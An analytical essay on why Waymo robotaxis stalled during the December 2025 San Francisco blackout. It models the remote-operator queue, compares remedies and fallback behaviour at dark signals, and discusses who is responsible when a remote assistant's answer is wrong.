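A correct answer does little good if the car blocks an intersection for fifteen minutes while waiting for it. During a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests faster than its operators could answer them. The fullest accounts are two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo submitted its filing on January 30, 2026. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that a company representative had declined to give the commission the figures three weeks earlier. The city replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments.

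### The blackout hour by hour

The first power cut of the day began at about 9:40 a.m., according to CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power*. Waymo detected some dark traffic signals from noon. At 2:18 p.m. firefighters set out for a burning electrical substation, and by 3 p.m. about 30% of San Francisco had no power.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Waymo states that the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. It began calling cars back to its depot at about 3 p.m. only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark signals while waiting for answers, which added to the congestion.

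Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the surge began. It made the decision around the time the power company's repair estimates turned out to be too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The public announcement came a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025).

Waymo let passengers finish their trips, so some cars were probably still crossing dark signals after the suspension. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in all that day. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

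### Stops, retrievals and blocked crews

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, an average of about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both mistook these for more than 1,500 separate cars. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says the count also includes cars delayed by ordinary traffic. The count is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of long waits for an answer. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

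More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, but counts of these retrievals differ, and the public records do not resolve the difference. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved two more cars. SFCTA puts the total at 63 or more. SFMTA found records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, and thinks the true number is higher because crews in an emergency have little time for paperwork.

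The city identified 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transit vehicles, one for 41 minutes. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Near a fire in Chinatown, another car completely blocked a street that a fire crew needed, while a dispatcher waited on hold with the company.

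That dispatcher was calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A similar problem had occurred on June 8, 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes brought no effective response, according to SFMTA.

The two sides also disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo dates the surge to 5 p.m., but firefighters on their way to the substation had to move one of its cars soon after 2:20 p.m., and the head of the city's emergency department said problems began almost immediately. Both accounts could be right if there were few early stops, or if something other than slow answers caused them.

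Waymo initially said it had closely coordinated with city officials throughout, but Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had to call the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road. At a hearing in March 2026, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, took full responsibility for "communication gaps".

### The part played by the mobile network

The blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote operators. Waymo partly confirmed this when a spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. This seems to be the company's only public statement about the network's role. In its blog post a day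 later and its filing with the commission, Waymo blamed the number of requests and did not mention the network.

The cars are unlikely to have lost all contact with Waymo's operators. Waymo recorded a surge of requests, which means that many must have reached the operators. The cars that sent a request about a dark signal and later drove on had presumably also received a reply, since they wait for one.

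A weak connection is more plausible, and it would have made the shortage of operators worse. InsideEVs points out that the operators' video takes a lot of bandwidth when many cars ask at once. If slow video lengthens each answer from 60 to 75 seconds, 40 operators can give 32 answers a minute instead of 40.

On the available evidence, the delays came mainly from too many requests and less from the network, but almost all of that evidence comes from Waymo. Waymo could separate the two causes by using its logs to measure how long each car's request took to reach the operations center, which reflects the network, and how long it then waited for an operator to open it, which reflects staffing. The company does not appear to have published either measurement.

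### Why ordinary demand is a poor guide

On an ordinary day, cars request help for unrelated reasons. One car meets an unusual pattern of cones while another has a dirty cabin, and a busy minute in Phoenix may coincide with a quiet one in Atlanta. In a large fleet, busy and quiet periods tend to even out, so a company needs few spare operators. During a power failure, however, every car in the area has the same reason to request help at the same time.

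Suppose 800 cars share 40 operators and each answer takes one minute. These numbers are only illustrative, though 800 is close to the number of Waymo cars in the blackout area. If each car drives for four hours between questions, about three operators are busy at any moment. With ten operators, only about one question in 400 would have to wait, so 40 seems to be far more than needed at this rate.

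Now suppose that the signals fail and each car asks after every four minutes of driving. The operators can give 40 answers a minute, and each answer lets one car drive for four minutes, so only 40 × 4 = 160 cars are moving at any time. The other 640 are stopped, with operators dealing with 40 of them and 600 waiting. Each request therefore takes 640 / 40 = 16 minutes.

More generally, let N be the number of cars, c the number of operators, h the minutes an answer takes, and T the minutes each car drives between questions. When the operators cannot keep up, the average time per request is

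Nh/c − T

The first term is the time the operators need to answer every car once, which is 20 minutes in the example. The queue disappears when the whole expression falls to h, the one minute it takes to answer a question. This happens when each car drives for at least 19 minutes between questions.

| Driving time between questions | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
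| 4 hours | 797 | 3 | 1 min |
| 1 hour | 787 | 13 | 1 min |
| 19 min | 760 | 40 | 1 min |
| 10 min | 400 | 400 | 10 min |
| 4 min | 160 | 640 | 16 min |
| 2 min | 80 | 720 | 18 min |

The table is based on a steady flow of requests. In practice, requests arrive in bunches, so cars that each send one every 19 minutes would still wait about half a minute on average for a free operator.

When the interval between a car's requests shortens from 19 minutes to 10, the number of stopped cars rises from 40 to 400, although each car sends requests less than twice as often. If the interval suddenly dropped from four hours to four minutes, half the fleet would be stopped about four minutes later. The San Francisco blackout spread over several hours, which should have given Waymo more time to react.

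A supervisor can track a backlog better by the number of waiting cars and the age of the oldest request than by the number of answers. Once all 40 operators are busy, they give 40 answers a minute whether 100 cars are waiting or 600. New requests also settle at 40 a minute, because a waiting car sends no new ones. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It should detect the start of a surge, but an alert based only on new requests could end while hundreds of cars are still waiting.

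Real queues can be worse than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking others. Smith also suspects that companies have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause longer delays than the shortage of operators alone. For example, an operator who answers the fourth car in a lane before the first has probably wasted a minute, because the answer may expire before the car can move. If a fifth of all answers were wasted this way, only 128 cars would be moving and each useful answer would take 21 minutes to arrive. Congestion also eases the queue, because a car stuck in traffic reaches fewer intersections and sends fewer requests.

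If a company adds cars without adding operators, the delay grows faster than the fleet. With 1,600 cars and the same 40 operators, 160 cars would still be moving, but each request would take 36 minutes. When Waymo opposed a required response time for passenger support, it told the commission that staffing levels may vary as fleets grow and cars become able to handle more by themselves. This is reasonable for ordinary days, but in an outage the number of operators needed depends on how many cars face the same difficulty and how often they request help with it. A low rate of requests on other days is a poor predictor of either.

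### Comparing the remedies

The company in the example can add operators, prioritize the most harmful stops, apply one answer to several cars, or take cars off the road. The table shows the effect each option would have when cars send requests every four minutes.

| Change to the example | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 640 | 16 min |
| 80 operators | 320 | 480 | 6 min |
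| 160 operators | 640 | 160 | about 1 min |
| Priority for the most harmful 10% of stops | 160 | 640 | about 1 min for those, almost 18 for the rest |
| Each answer serves five cars | about 760 | about 40 | about 1 min |
| 200 cars in the area | 160 | 40 | about 1 min |

Sharing answers helps most when signals are dark, because it removes most of the questions and keeps the cars in service. Prioritizing is probably the cheapest remedy and works for any kind of question. Taking cars off the road is safest when nobody yet knows what is wrong. Extra operators are expensive but may be the only way to maintain full service when each scene needs its own answer, as at intersections where police officers are directing traffic.

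#### More operators

To clear the queue with staff alone, the company would need 160 operators, of whom about three would be busy on an ordinary day. It therefore has to call in people who can start quickly. In the sudden version of the example, nearly 600 cars would be stopped after ten minutes, so operators who need half an hour to log in would start with a full backlog. People who work only in emergencies would also need regular practice, or they may make more mistakes than the usual staff.

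Telling the 40 operators to work twice as fast would shorten each request to 6 minutes, as would doubling their number. But they would probably also miss more, as the radiologists did when they read scans at double speed.

Waymo's operators serve all its cities, so it can move them to wherever demand is highest. Even if all of the roughly 70 people on duty worldwide dealt only with the 800 cars in the example, each request would take more than 7 minutes, and cars in other cities would get no answers. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that the company has "dynamic systems" for adding operators. He also said that where its operators were located, including those overseas, had made no difference in the blackout. According to KQED, Cooper said Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. Without that number,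 outsiders cannot judge whether Waymo would handle the next surge better.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal vehicle safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings and Koopman both argue that companies should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. SFMTA wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. A company can run part of such an exercise without stopping any cars by sending its operators several hundred recorded requests at once and measuring how long they take to answer. The company could also call in off-duty staff and count how many are answering requests 15 minutes later.

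The first-responder hotline would have been much easier to staff. The dispatchers made 31 calls over about five hours and spent 156 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One person reserved for these calls could probably have handled nearly all of them, and a second would have covered any that overlapped. Police officers and firefighters may have been calling the same line from the street, so the full demand was probably higher. Cooper told the hearing that Waymo now keeps a line open for large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

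#### Priority for blocked intersections

Answering the cars that cause the most harm first reduces the total harm, though it does not get more cars moving, because the operators still give 40 answers a minute. A car waiting behind a stop line on an empty street may inconvenience only its passenger, while one in the middle of an intersection can hold up four streets of traffic. If the tenth of cars causing the most harm go first, each is answered in about a minute, and the others wait less than two minutes longer than before.

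The company needs a way to recognize the cars that most urgently need to move. It could rank a request higher if the car is inside an intersection, has a bus behind it, or detects a siren, or if someone has called the hotline about it. The rank should also rise with waiting time, or some cars would never get an answer in a long outage. When several robotaxis are stopped in a line, the first should get the priority of the most urgent car in the line, because an ambulance stuck behind the third car benefits only if the first two move as well.

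Waymo told the supervisors that it was creating a triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA, but did not describe how the system ranks them.

#### One answer for many cars

Many of the questions in a blackout are repeats. If an operator has just confirmed that a signal is dark, the next car to arrive does not need to ask again. If five cars share each answer, each car needs to ask only once every 20 minutes of driving. The 40 operators can just keep up with that, since their limit is one question per car every 19 minutes.

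Jain said at the hearing that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact an operator (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

When several cars use the same answer, they may all act on the same mistake. If operators are as accurate as before, the average number of wrong permissions per crossing stays the same, but several can occur together at one intersection. A company with enough cars on the same streets could have a second operator check each answer. If ten cars use each answer and two operators must agree on it, the workload is the same as when five cars use an answer from one operator.

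Cars should share only facts that apply to all of them and change slowly, such as a traffic light being out. They should not share an officer's wave, which may be meant for one car. Sharing answers leaves operators with fewer questions, but those that remain are likely to be harder and take more than a minute each.

#### Fewer cars in the area

With 200 cars instead of 800, the operators can keep up, and 160 cars are still moving. The other 600 would only occupy the street without taking anyone anywhere, so in the example the company loses almost no service by removing them.

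A car heading home may have to cross several dark signals and send a request to a remote person at each one, so sending 600 cars home at once could lengthen the queue for a while. Having empty cars park legally where they are and then releasing them in small groups works better, and Waymo says it did this. Cars with passengers are harder to handle, because ending a trip early clears the street but may leave someone in an unlit neighborhood when other transport is also limited. San Francisco's regional trains and light rail both cut service during the blackout.

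Timing matters more than the exact number of cars. Waymo suspended rides only after the surge had lasted almost an hour. A fixed rule, such as accepting no new trips in an area once the average wait there passes two minutes, would stop rides sooner and would not depend on the power company's forecasts. The city's fire and emergency departments also want their "avoid the area" messages sent directly to Waymo's software. Cooper did not commit to this at the hearing.

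Waymo has since tried reducing its fleet in advance. It tracked a storm that reached the Bay Area on November 18, 2026, cut the number of cars on the road, and paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck but does not help those still on the road. A company also can't reduce its fleet before a substation fire, because it gets no forecast as it does for a storm.

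### Mass stoppages in other fleets

Waymo's competitors have revealed little about how they fared in the San Francisco blackout. Zoox did not answer questions from Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell about its service that day. Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected, but the commission, in its questions to the companies, used Tesla as an example of a service with a driver in the car. A fleet with drivers does not need remote confirmation, so Tesla's experience that day does not show how well it would staff a remote confirmation service.

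The closest parallel is in Wuhan, China, where more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on March 31, 2026, some of them in fast traffic. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the trouble began at 8:57 p.m. and that there were minor collisions. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). The police did not say what had failed, and there is no public evidence that the cars were waiting for answers from remote operators.

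If the fault was in Baidu's own systems, an operations center shared by several cities might not have helped, because such a fault could stop cars in every city at once or cut off the operators. The company would also need staff who could go to the stopped cars. AP reports that one passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an emergency button, was told that help was on the way, and eventually got out without help.

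Crews on the street are much slower than remote operators. If 100 cars need a visit, ten crews are available and each visit takes half an hour including the drive, the last car waits about five hours. Waymo had a smaller version of this problem on July 4, 2026, when dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco. Some ran out of charge, and tow trucks had to remove them. Remote operators can't move a car that has no charge, so a plan for mass outages has to include tow trucks and drivers as well.

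## Choosing automated checks and a fallback when no answer comes

A car can often settle a question about a dark signal without an operator by watching longer or by using information from other cars, the power company or the intersection itself. It also needs a plan for when an operator doesn't answer in time.

### Automated sources of signal state

#### The car's own repeated observation

The simplest check is for the vehicle to keep watching the signal. A few seconds of watching will rule out a flashing signal. A burned-out red lamp is harder to rule out, and more dangerous, because drivers on the cross street have a green light and no reason to stop. Watching a full signal cycle, often one to two minutes, would reveal the fault when the green lamp came on. Checking a second signal head is faster, and most approaches have at least two.

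Looking again helps only if the new look is unlikely to repeat the same error. Suppose low sun makes the software misread a working lamp as unlit in 10% of looks. Three independent looks would all be wrong one time in 1,000. But three video frames taken a tenth of a second apart share the same glare, so they would all be wrong nearly one time in ten. Creeping forward a meter may give the car more information than another hundred frames from the same spot.

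Every driverless car can do this without a network, but it works less well in the dark. On the day of the blackout, the sun set in San Francisco at about 4:54 p.m., minutes before Waymo's surge of requests began. Jain, the Waymo product director, blamed the scale of the outage and the system's "cautious approach" to fully dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Nightfall may also have contributed, because unlit signals are hard to see without streetlights. Waymo could check this by comparing requests per crossing before and after sunset.

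#### Reports from the rest of the fleet

A car that finds a dead signal can send the location and time to a server, which passes them to other cars. Several reports are more reliable than one because glare that misleads a northbound car at 4 p.m. rarely misleads an eastbound car ten minutes later. However, the cars run the same software, so a fault in it could cause many of them to send the same wrong report.

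Reports also go out of date. If Waymo's 7,000 crossings of dark signals in the blackout had been spread evenly over 11 hours and 400 intersections (an invented number), a car would have passed each one about every 38 minutes. In practice, reports would be fresher on busy streets, and some quiet streets might have none. A company with a large fleet can therefore map an outage well but may not know whether power has just returned at a particular corner. A company with few cars in the city can't do either.

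#### Power company data

Utilities detect outages through equipment on their lines and customers' meters, and large utilities generally publish outage maps. These maps can show that a neighborhood has lost power before any car has driven there. But they show outages for customers, not for traffic signals, which may have backup batteries or draw power from a different circuit.

PG&E, San Francisco's power company, said it "began to experience a significant outage" at 1:09 p.m., according to Smart Cities Dive (2025), but Waymo's cars had detected dark signals from noon. PG&E's live data may not have been late, since smaller power cuts earlier in the day may explain the gap. Still, the gap suggests that a car should not wait for the power company to declare a major outage before acting on dark signals its cameras detect.

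#### Messages from the intersection

Some intersections broadcast the state of their signals by radio, up to ten times a second. These Signal Phase and Timing messages give the current signal for each movement through the intersection, often with the time until the next change. A separate map message links each movement to a lane. The standard format also has codes for flashing and dark signals. A vehicle could use the broadcast to determine its signal when a bus hides the light or two signal heads seem to conflict.

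In a power failure, however, the transmitter may lose power along with the lamps, and the car can't tell this from a broken radio. A transmitter with its own battery could report that the lamps are dark. The format also has a flag for manual control, but it covers an officer who operates the signal from its control cabinet, not one who directs traffic by hand in the road. Because a message can be forged or wrongly configured, the car should compare it with what its own sensors detect. Most American intersections do not broadcast these messages, so a fleet can't depend on them.

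### What Waymo changed after the blackout

Waymo chose to give its cars information about the outage. Three days after the blackout, it announced that it was rolling out "specific power outage context" to the fleet. By the end of January it had a system for marking a region as blacked out, and it told the California commission that this would reduce requests about dead signals.

An invented example shows why such a mark can help so much. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 2,000 is dead, and the software mistakes a working signal for a dead one on one approach in 1,000. A signal that looks dead is then working about two times in three, so the car should ask. Now suppose 80% of the signals in the area have no power, and the car's software takes this into account. A signal that looks dead is then working only about one time in 4,000, which is low enough, in the first cost example,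 for the car to go without asking.

Waymo's representatives have described the new behavior in different ways. Wang reports Jain as saying that cars in a regional outage do not need to ask at all. Axios quotes Drutchas, the Waymo attorney, as saying that a car proceeds "even if it hasn't gotten a response", which suggests that it asks first. A car that asks and waits before going gives an available operator some chance to notice a police officer, while a car that never asks relies entirely on its own software. Waymo may use both methods, but it does not appear to have explained when each applies.

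It also hasn't said who or what marks a region, or when the mark ends. If power returned in the example but the mark stayed, two out of three signals that looked dead would be working, but the software would still assume that only one in 4,000 was. The mark should expire unless someone renews it, and cars that detect working signals should be able to cancel it street by street. The mark should not change how the car treats people directing traffic.

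No company or agency seems to have published results from a later outage showing how well the update works. SFMTA mentions that stoppages continued in San Francisco in the days after December 20 as outages persisted, but these are a poor test because Waymo announced the update only on December 23 and was still installing it. A useful report on the next outage would give the number of dark signals crossed in marked regions, the number of those crossings that involved a request, and the number that reviewers later judged to be wrong.

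### Comparing automated and human checks

The best source of an answer depends on the scene.

| Scene | Best automated check | What an operator can add | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead signal, nobody directing traffic | Repeated looks and outage data | Little | Car |
| Flashing signal | A few seconds of video | Little | Car |
| Bus hiding the light | A broadcast, or waiting for the bus to move | Nothing, if every camera is blocked | Car |
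| Signal heads that conflict | A broadcast, or watching a full cycle | May recognize a damaged or twisted signal head | Operator, if the conflict remains |
| Officer directing traffic | Gesture recognition | Whom the gesture is for, and whether the officer has left | Operator, while the car watches for changes |
| Drivers improvising an order | Tracking who stopped first | What the drivers have settled on | Operator for the pattern, car for the gap |

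An automated check suits a dead signal because the law supplies a rule and the car can measure most of what the rule requires. It is less suited to traffic where drivers improvise. Hogan calls driving "a social behavior" and points out that when lights fail, drivers create their own order by nodding and waving. A car that knows from the four-way-stop rule who should go next still can't tell from that rule whether a frustrated driver is about to go out of turn.

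People are better at reading such scenes, but a remote operator sees them after a delay, and a driver may have stopped waving before the operator answers. The operator can help more by reporting a pattern that lasts, such as "two cars are going at a time from each side", and letting the car time its crossing to fit.

#### Could an AI model read the scene instead?

A vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about images in words, could in principle answer the same prompt as an operator without making vehicles wait in a queue. The evidence that it can replace an operator is weak. In the simulator study by Marques and colleagues, two such models caught most dangerous paths only when they also flagged about half of the safe ones. Chen and colleagues used an AI model as the helper, but they tested when to ask it, not whether it was better than a person.

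Even so, a mediocre model could be better than a long queue. At the earlier example's costs, and with a 1% chance that going is wrong, a model with error rates like those in the simulator study would cost about 21 per request. Asking an operator costs about 10 on a quiet day and 305 in the backlog. This comparison favors the model because it assigns a cost of only 20 to each wrong refusal. If a model refused half of all safe crossings during an outage, many cars would remain stuck.

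The simulator study also tested whether a planned path would lead to a collision. Good performance on that test would not establish that a model can read an officer's gestures, which requires several seconds of video and a judgment about whom each gesture addresses. The division in the table seems reasonable for now, but it may not last because these models are improving quickly. A company can run each new model on the same scenes its operators see, without acting on the model's answers, and compare how often each wrongly gives permission. Until a model does at least as well as the operators on scenes with officers, its safest use there is to hold a car or alert an operator rather than send the car through.

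### When the answer is late or the link is lost

If an answer is late but the link still works, the operations center can tell the car how long the queue is, and the answer may still come. If the link is lost, no answer will come, outage information stops updating, and passengers may be unable to reach support staff. The car can tell the two apart by exchanging a brief message with the center every second and treating several missed replies as a lost link.

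Designers should expect traffic signals and a car's connection to remote staff to fail together, since the San Francisco blackout also disrupted cellular service. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, asks whether Waymo's cars can use several cellular networks and some alternative to them. A car should also store timestamped outage information before it loses the connection.

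Smith suggests that help can also fail when operators reach a car but it rejects all their suggestions. The request may then look answered in the queue's records even though the car has not moved. It should go back near the front of the queue, to a more experienced operator who can see why the car rejected the suggestions.

#### The four choices

Continuing to wait is right when an officer has told the car to stop, because the order still applies however long the delay. At an ordinary dead signal, the car blocks other drivers while it waits, and it can wait only as long as its battery lasts. Battery life was the limit for some cars in the fireworks traffic described in ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

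Treating the intersection as a four-way stop is a suitable fallback when the car has identified the signal as dead with high confidence and nobody is directing traffic. The right to cross comes from the law, and the evidence comes from the car's own sensors, so an operator's silence does not count as permission. Waiting longer does not make crossing safer, so when a timer expires, the car should reassess the evidence from its sensors rather than cross automatically.

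One fallback is to turn right instead of crossing. In California, a right turn after a full stop is generally legal at both a red light and a dead one, unless a sign or a red arrow forbids it, so the car may not need to tell them apart. It must still yield to traffic and pedestrians and obey any officer. The car can't turn right from a middle lane, and the next signal may be dead too.

Pulling over to park is best when the wait will be long, and Waymo told its cars to do this during the blackout. But a car at a stop line may have no legal space beside it, so if the center reports a ten-minute queue and the next signal is dead, the car should park a block early. When a car cannot proceed, Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their belts on, although they may choose to leave, and its support staff contact them. The car should store these instructions so that it can give them even if the link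 is down.

### Why a stopped car may not be in a minimal risk condition

Under J3016, a Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, without human help. Depending on what has gone wrong, this can mean leaving the active lanes or simply stopping in the current one, so the condition does not guarantee that the vehicle will end up somewhere safe.

Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet. If a waiting car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, Smith would class its system as Level 4. If the car just pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, Smith thinks it is arguably more accurate to class the system as Level 3, which may depend on a person to take over on request.

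A car at the stop line of a dead signal is initially where the law requires it to be, and a human driver would stop there too. The classification becomes doubtful if the car is still there a minute later, when a human driver would have taken their turn and gone. A car stopped inside the junction is worse, because drivers approach it from several sides without working signals to guide them, and it may block buses and ambulances. It is stable and stopped, but other road users face more risk than if it had continued.

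Stopping at once can still be the least dangerous option after a serious failure, such as loss of steering. That reason doesn't apply to a car waiting for an answer, because it can still steer, brake and detect its surroundings. Designers should therefore set a time limit on waiting in a traffic lane. The car should also enter a junction only if its software predicts that it can leave without help.

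### The ambulance in Austin

Early on a Sunday morning in March 2026, a Waymo car was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance.

A bystander's video, described by Axios, shows people urging the car to move. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a code on the car's side with a phone to reach Waymo's specialists. The officer took about 30 more seconds to get into the driver's seat, and nearly another minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

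It is unclear from the public account whether the car had requested advice or an operator had replied. But remote assistance is only advice, so it cannot force a car to move. Koopman commented that people can "muddle through" new and highly uncertain situations, where machine learning performs worst. In Las Vegas, some Zoox robotaxis similarly got stuck in an area blocked by police activity, and resolving the problem took about 10 minutes even with remote assistants' help.

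The officer intervened fairly quickly, but this depended on an officer being free during a mass shooting. SFMTA describes a longer routine in San Francisco, where firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's external speaker, and drive the car away themselves if the company cannot move it remotely. At the March hearing on the blackout, Waymo and city officials agreed that removing disabled cars depended too much on first responders, according to SFCTA.

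The method used in Austin also depended on the officer's phone. If a blackout takes down the cellular network, the car could lose contact with its operator while the officer is also unable to reach Waymo. First responders would then need a way to release the car without a network, such as a physical key, which the company would have to protect against theft and misuse.

### One dark signal, step by step

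The sequence below is for a car that has stopped at the line because the signal appears to be dead. The times are illustrative, and a company would have to set its own from tests.

| Time since stopping | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0–5 seconds | Watches every visible signal head and looks for anyone directing traffic. If its own view and the outage data agree that the signal is dead, and nobody is directing traffic, it crosses in turn without asking. |
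| 5 seconds | If still unsure, sends a question and keeps watching. |
| 5–30 seconds | Uses an answer if one arrives, after checking that it is still valid and the path is clear. |
| 30 seconds | Reconsiders with everything it has seen since stopping. If the evidence is now strong enough, it crosses in turn. |
| 60 seconds | If still unsure, turns right if it can do so lawfully and safely. |
| 90 seconds | Pulls over if there is a legal space within reach. |
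| 120 seconds | If still in a traffic lane, moves to the front of the operators' queue, and the company sends a crew. |

The last limit matches the two minutes after which California may count a stop as a stoppage event. The car stops waiting for an answer and goes straight to the 30-second step if the link has been down for 10 seconds or the center estimates a wait of more than two minutes. If the link is down at 120 seconds, the car can't request a crew, so the center should send one to the last known position of any car that has lost contact in a traffic lane.

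Two conditions override the times. If someone directing traffic tells the car to stop, it stays stopped until that order clearly ends. If an emergency vehicle needs to get past, the car should move aside at once, wherever it can do so safely.

Suppose the power failed four minutes ago and nobody has marked the region yet. The car stops, detects two unlit signal heads, and after five seconds asks the center whether the signal is dead. The center estimates a four-minute wait, so the car rechecks immediately but still can't tell. Over the next 20 seconds, six drivers on both roads stop and take turns without anyone directing them, which is enough evidence for the car to classify the signal as dead. It waits for its turn, crosses, withdraws its question to save operators' time, and reports the dead signal to the fleet.

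If a person in a reflective vest had stepped into the junction during those 20 seconds and raised a palm, the car would have stayed at the line and replaced its question about the lamp with one about the person. An operator is better placed to answer that question.

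## Deciding who is responsible and what evidence to demand

If the operator in that example mistook the raised palm for a wave, the car might pull out and hit a cyclist. The operator would not have touched the steering or the brakes, but the car would have stayed at the line without the operator's answer. Companies and their critics disagree about whether such an operator is driving. The dispute affects who needs a driver's license, whom an injured person can sue, and what the company must record.

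### Whether the operator is driving

Waymo says its operators "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The operator supplies one fact, which the software can reject, and the car handles the rest of the crossing. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, compares the arrangement to air traffic control and says nobody thinks less of a taxi driver who radios a dispatcher for help.

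Koopman replies with a thought experiment. A trolley follows a fixed path, so its operator only has to stop and go at traffic lights. If the operator accelerates into a red light, the operator is a driver who has run the light. Koopman then moves the operator to a remote center with a video feed, replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons, and lets software handle the lights it can identify with high confidence. Eventually the operator connects only when the software needs someone to identify a light as green or red, and the software uses the reply as one of many inputs. Finally, the company changes the job title to "remote assistant", which changes nothing technical. Koopman finds no earlier step at which the person clearly stopped driving.

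Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the operator's guidance is "just one additional input". Koopman answers that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to the car's computer. On this view, a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2, where a person must supervise the driving, for the few tens of seconds when it is asking for help.

Koopman concludes that anyone whose advice is highly likely to change what the vehicle does, in a way that affects safety, should owe other road users a duty of care. This conclusion depends only on what happens when the person answers, so it can apply to the last trolley operator as well as the first. Small changes can still add up to a large difference between their jobs, since the first controls the vehicle all day and the last answers an occasional question and leaves the software to watch for traffic. The test with false answers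 suggested earlier would show how likely the advice is to change what the vehicle does. The reply would work much like an accelerator if a company's cars went ahead after 99 of 100 wrong permissions, but "advice" would be a fairer description if they rejected half.

The legal definitions do not quite settle whether a remote operator who answers a car's question is driving or assisting. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* counts recognizing and classifying objects and events as part of driving, and defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the driving in real time. An operator who tells a car that a light is red arguably does a small part of the driving. However, the same rules, like J3016, treat information and advice as remote assistance, so the department probably regards operators who answer such questions as assistants.

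### Who answers for a wrong answer

The label matters most when somebody is hurt. A person hit by a driver who ran a red light can sue for negligence and bring the driver's employer into the case, but a person hurt by a defective machine has to bring a product liability claim, which Koopman describes as more expensive, more difficult and more likely to fail. Koopman, an engineer, not a lawyer, fears that companies will pass operators' mistakes through the software so that no person appears negligent.

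The fear may be overstated, because people who are not driving can still be negligent. An air traffic controller who clears a plane onto an occupied runway is not flying it, but still owes the passengers care. Miller uses this comparison to defend remote assistance, but it also suggests that assistants can be at fault. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

The two views differ less than the argument suggests when applied to particular mistakes at an intersection.

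| What happened | If the operator only advises | If the operator is partly driving |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reports a red light as unlit, and the car enters | The automated system relied on a wrong answer | The operator ran the light |
| The operator correctly reports an unlit signal, and the car misjudges a gap | The software made the error | The software made the error |
| An officer raises a palm after the operator last looked, and the car enters | The system used an answer that was out of date | The same, unless the operator should have looked again |

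Their only clear disagreement is about the first case, which resembles both the Austin error and the San Francisco red light. Even in that case, the company designed the question, trained the operator and chose how much weight the car gives the answer. The simplest arrangement would be for the company to accept responsibility for its operators' answers as if its own software had produced them. An injured person would then not have to prove whether the human or the machine made the mistake.

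### The Senate inquiry

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies on February 3, 2026, and published its findings at the end of March. All seven refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. Tesla's refusal troubled the office most, because the company's operators can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

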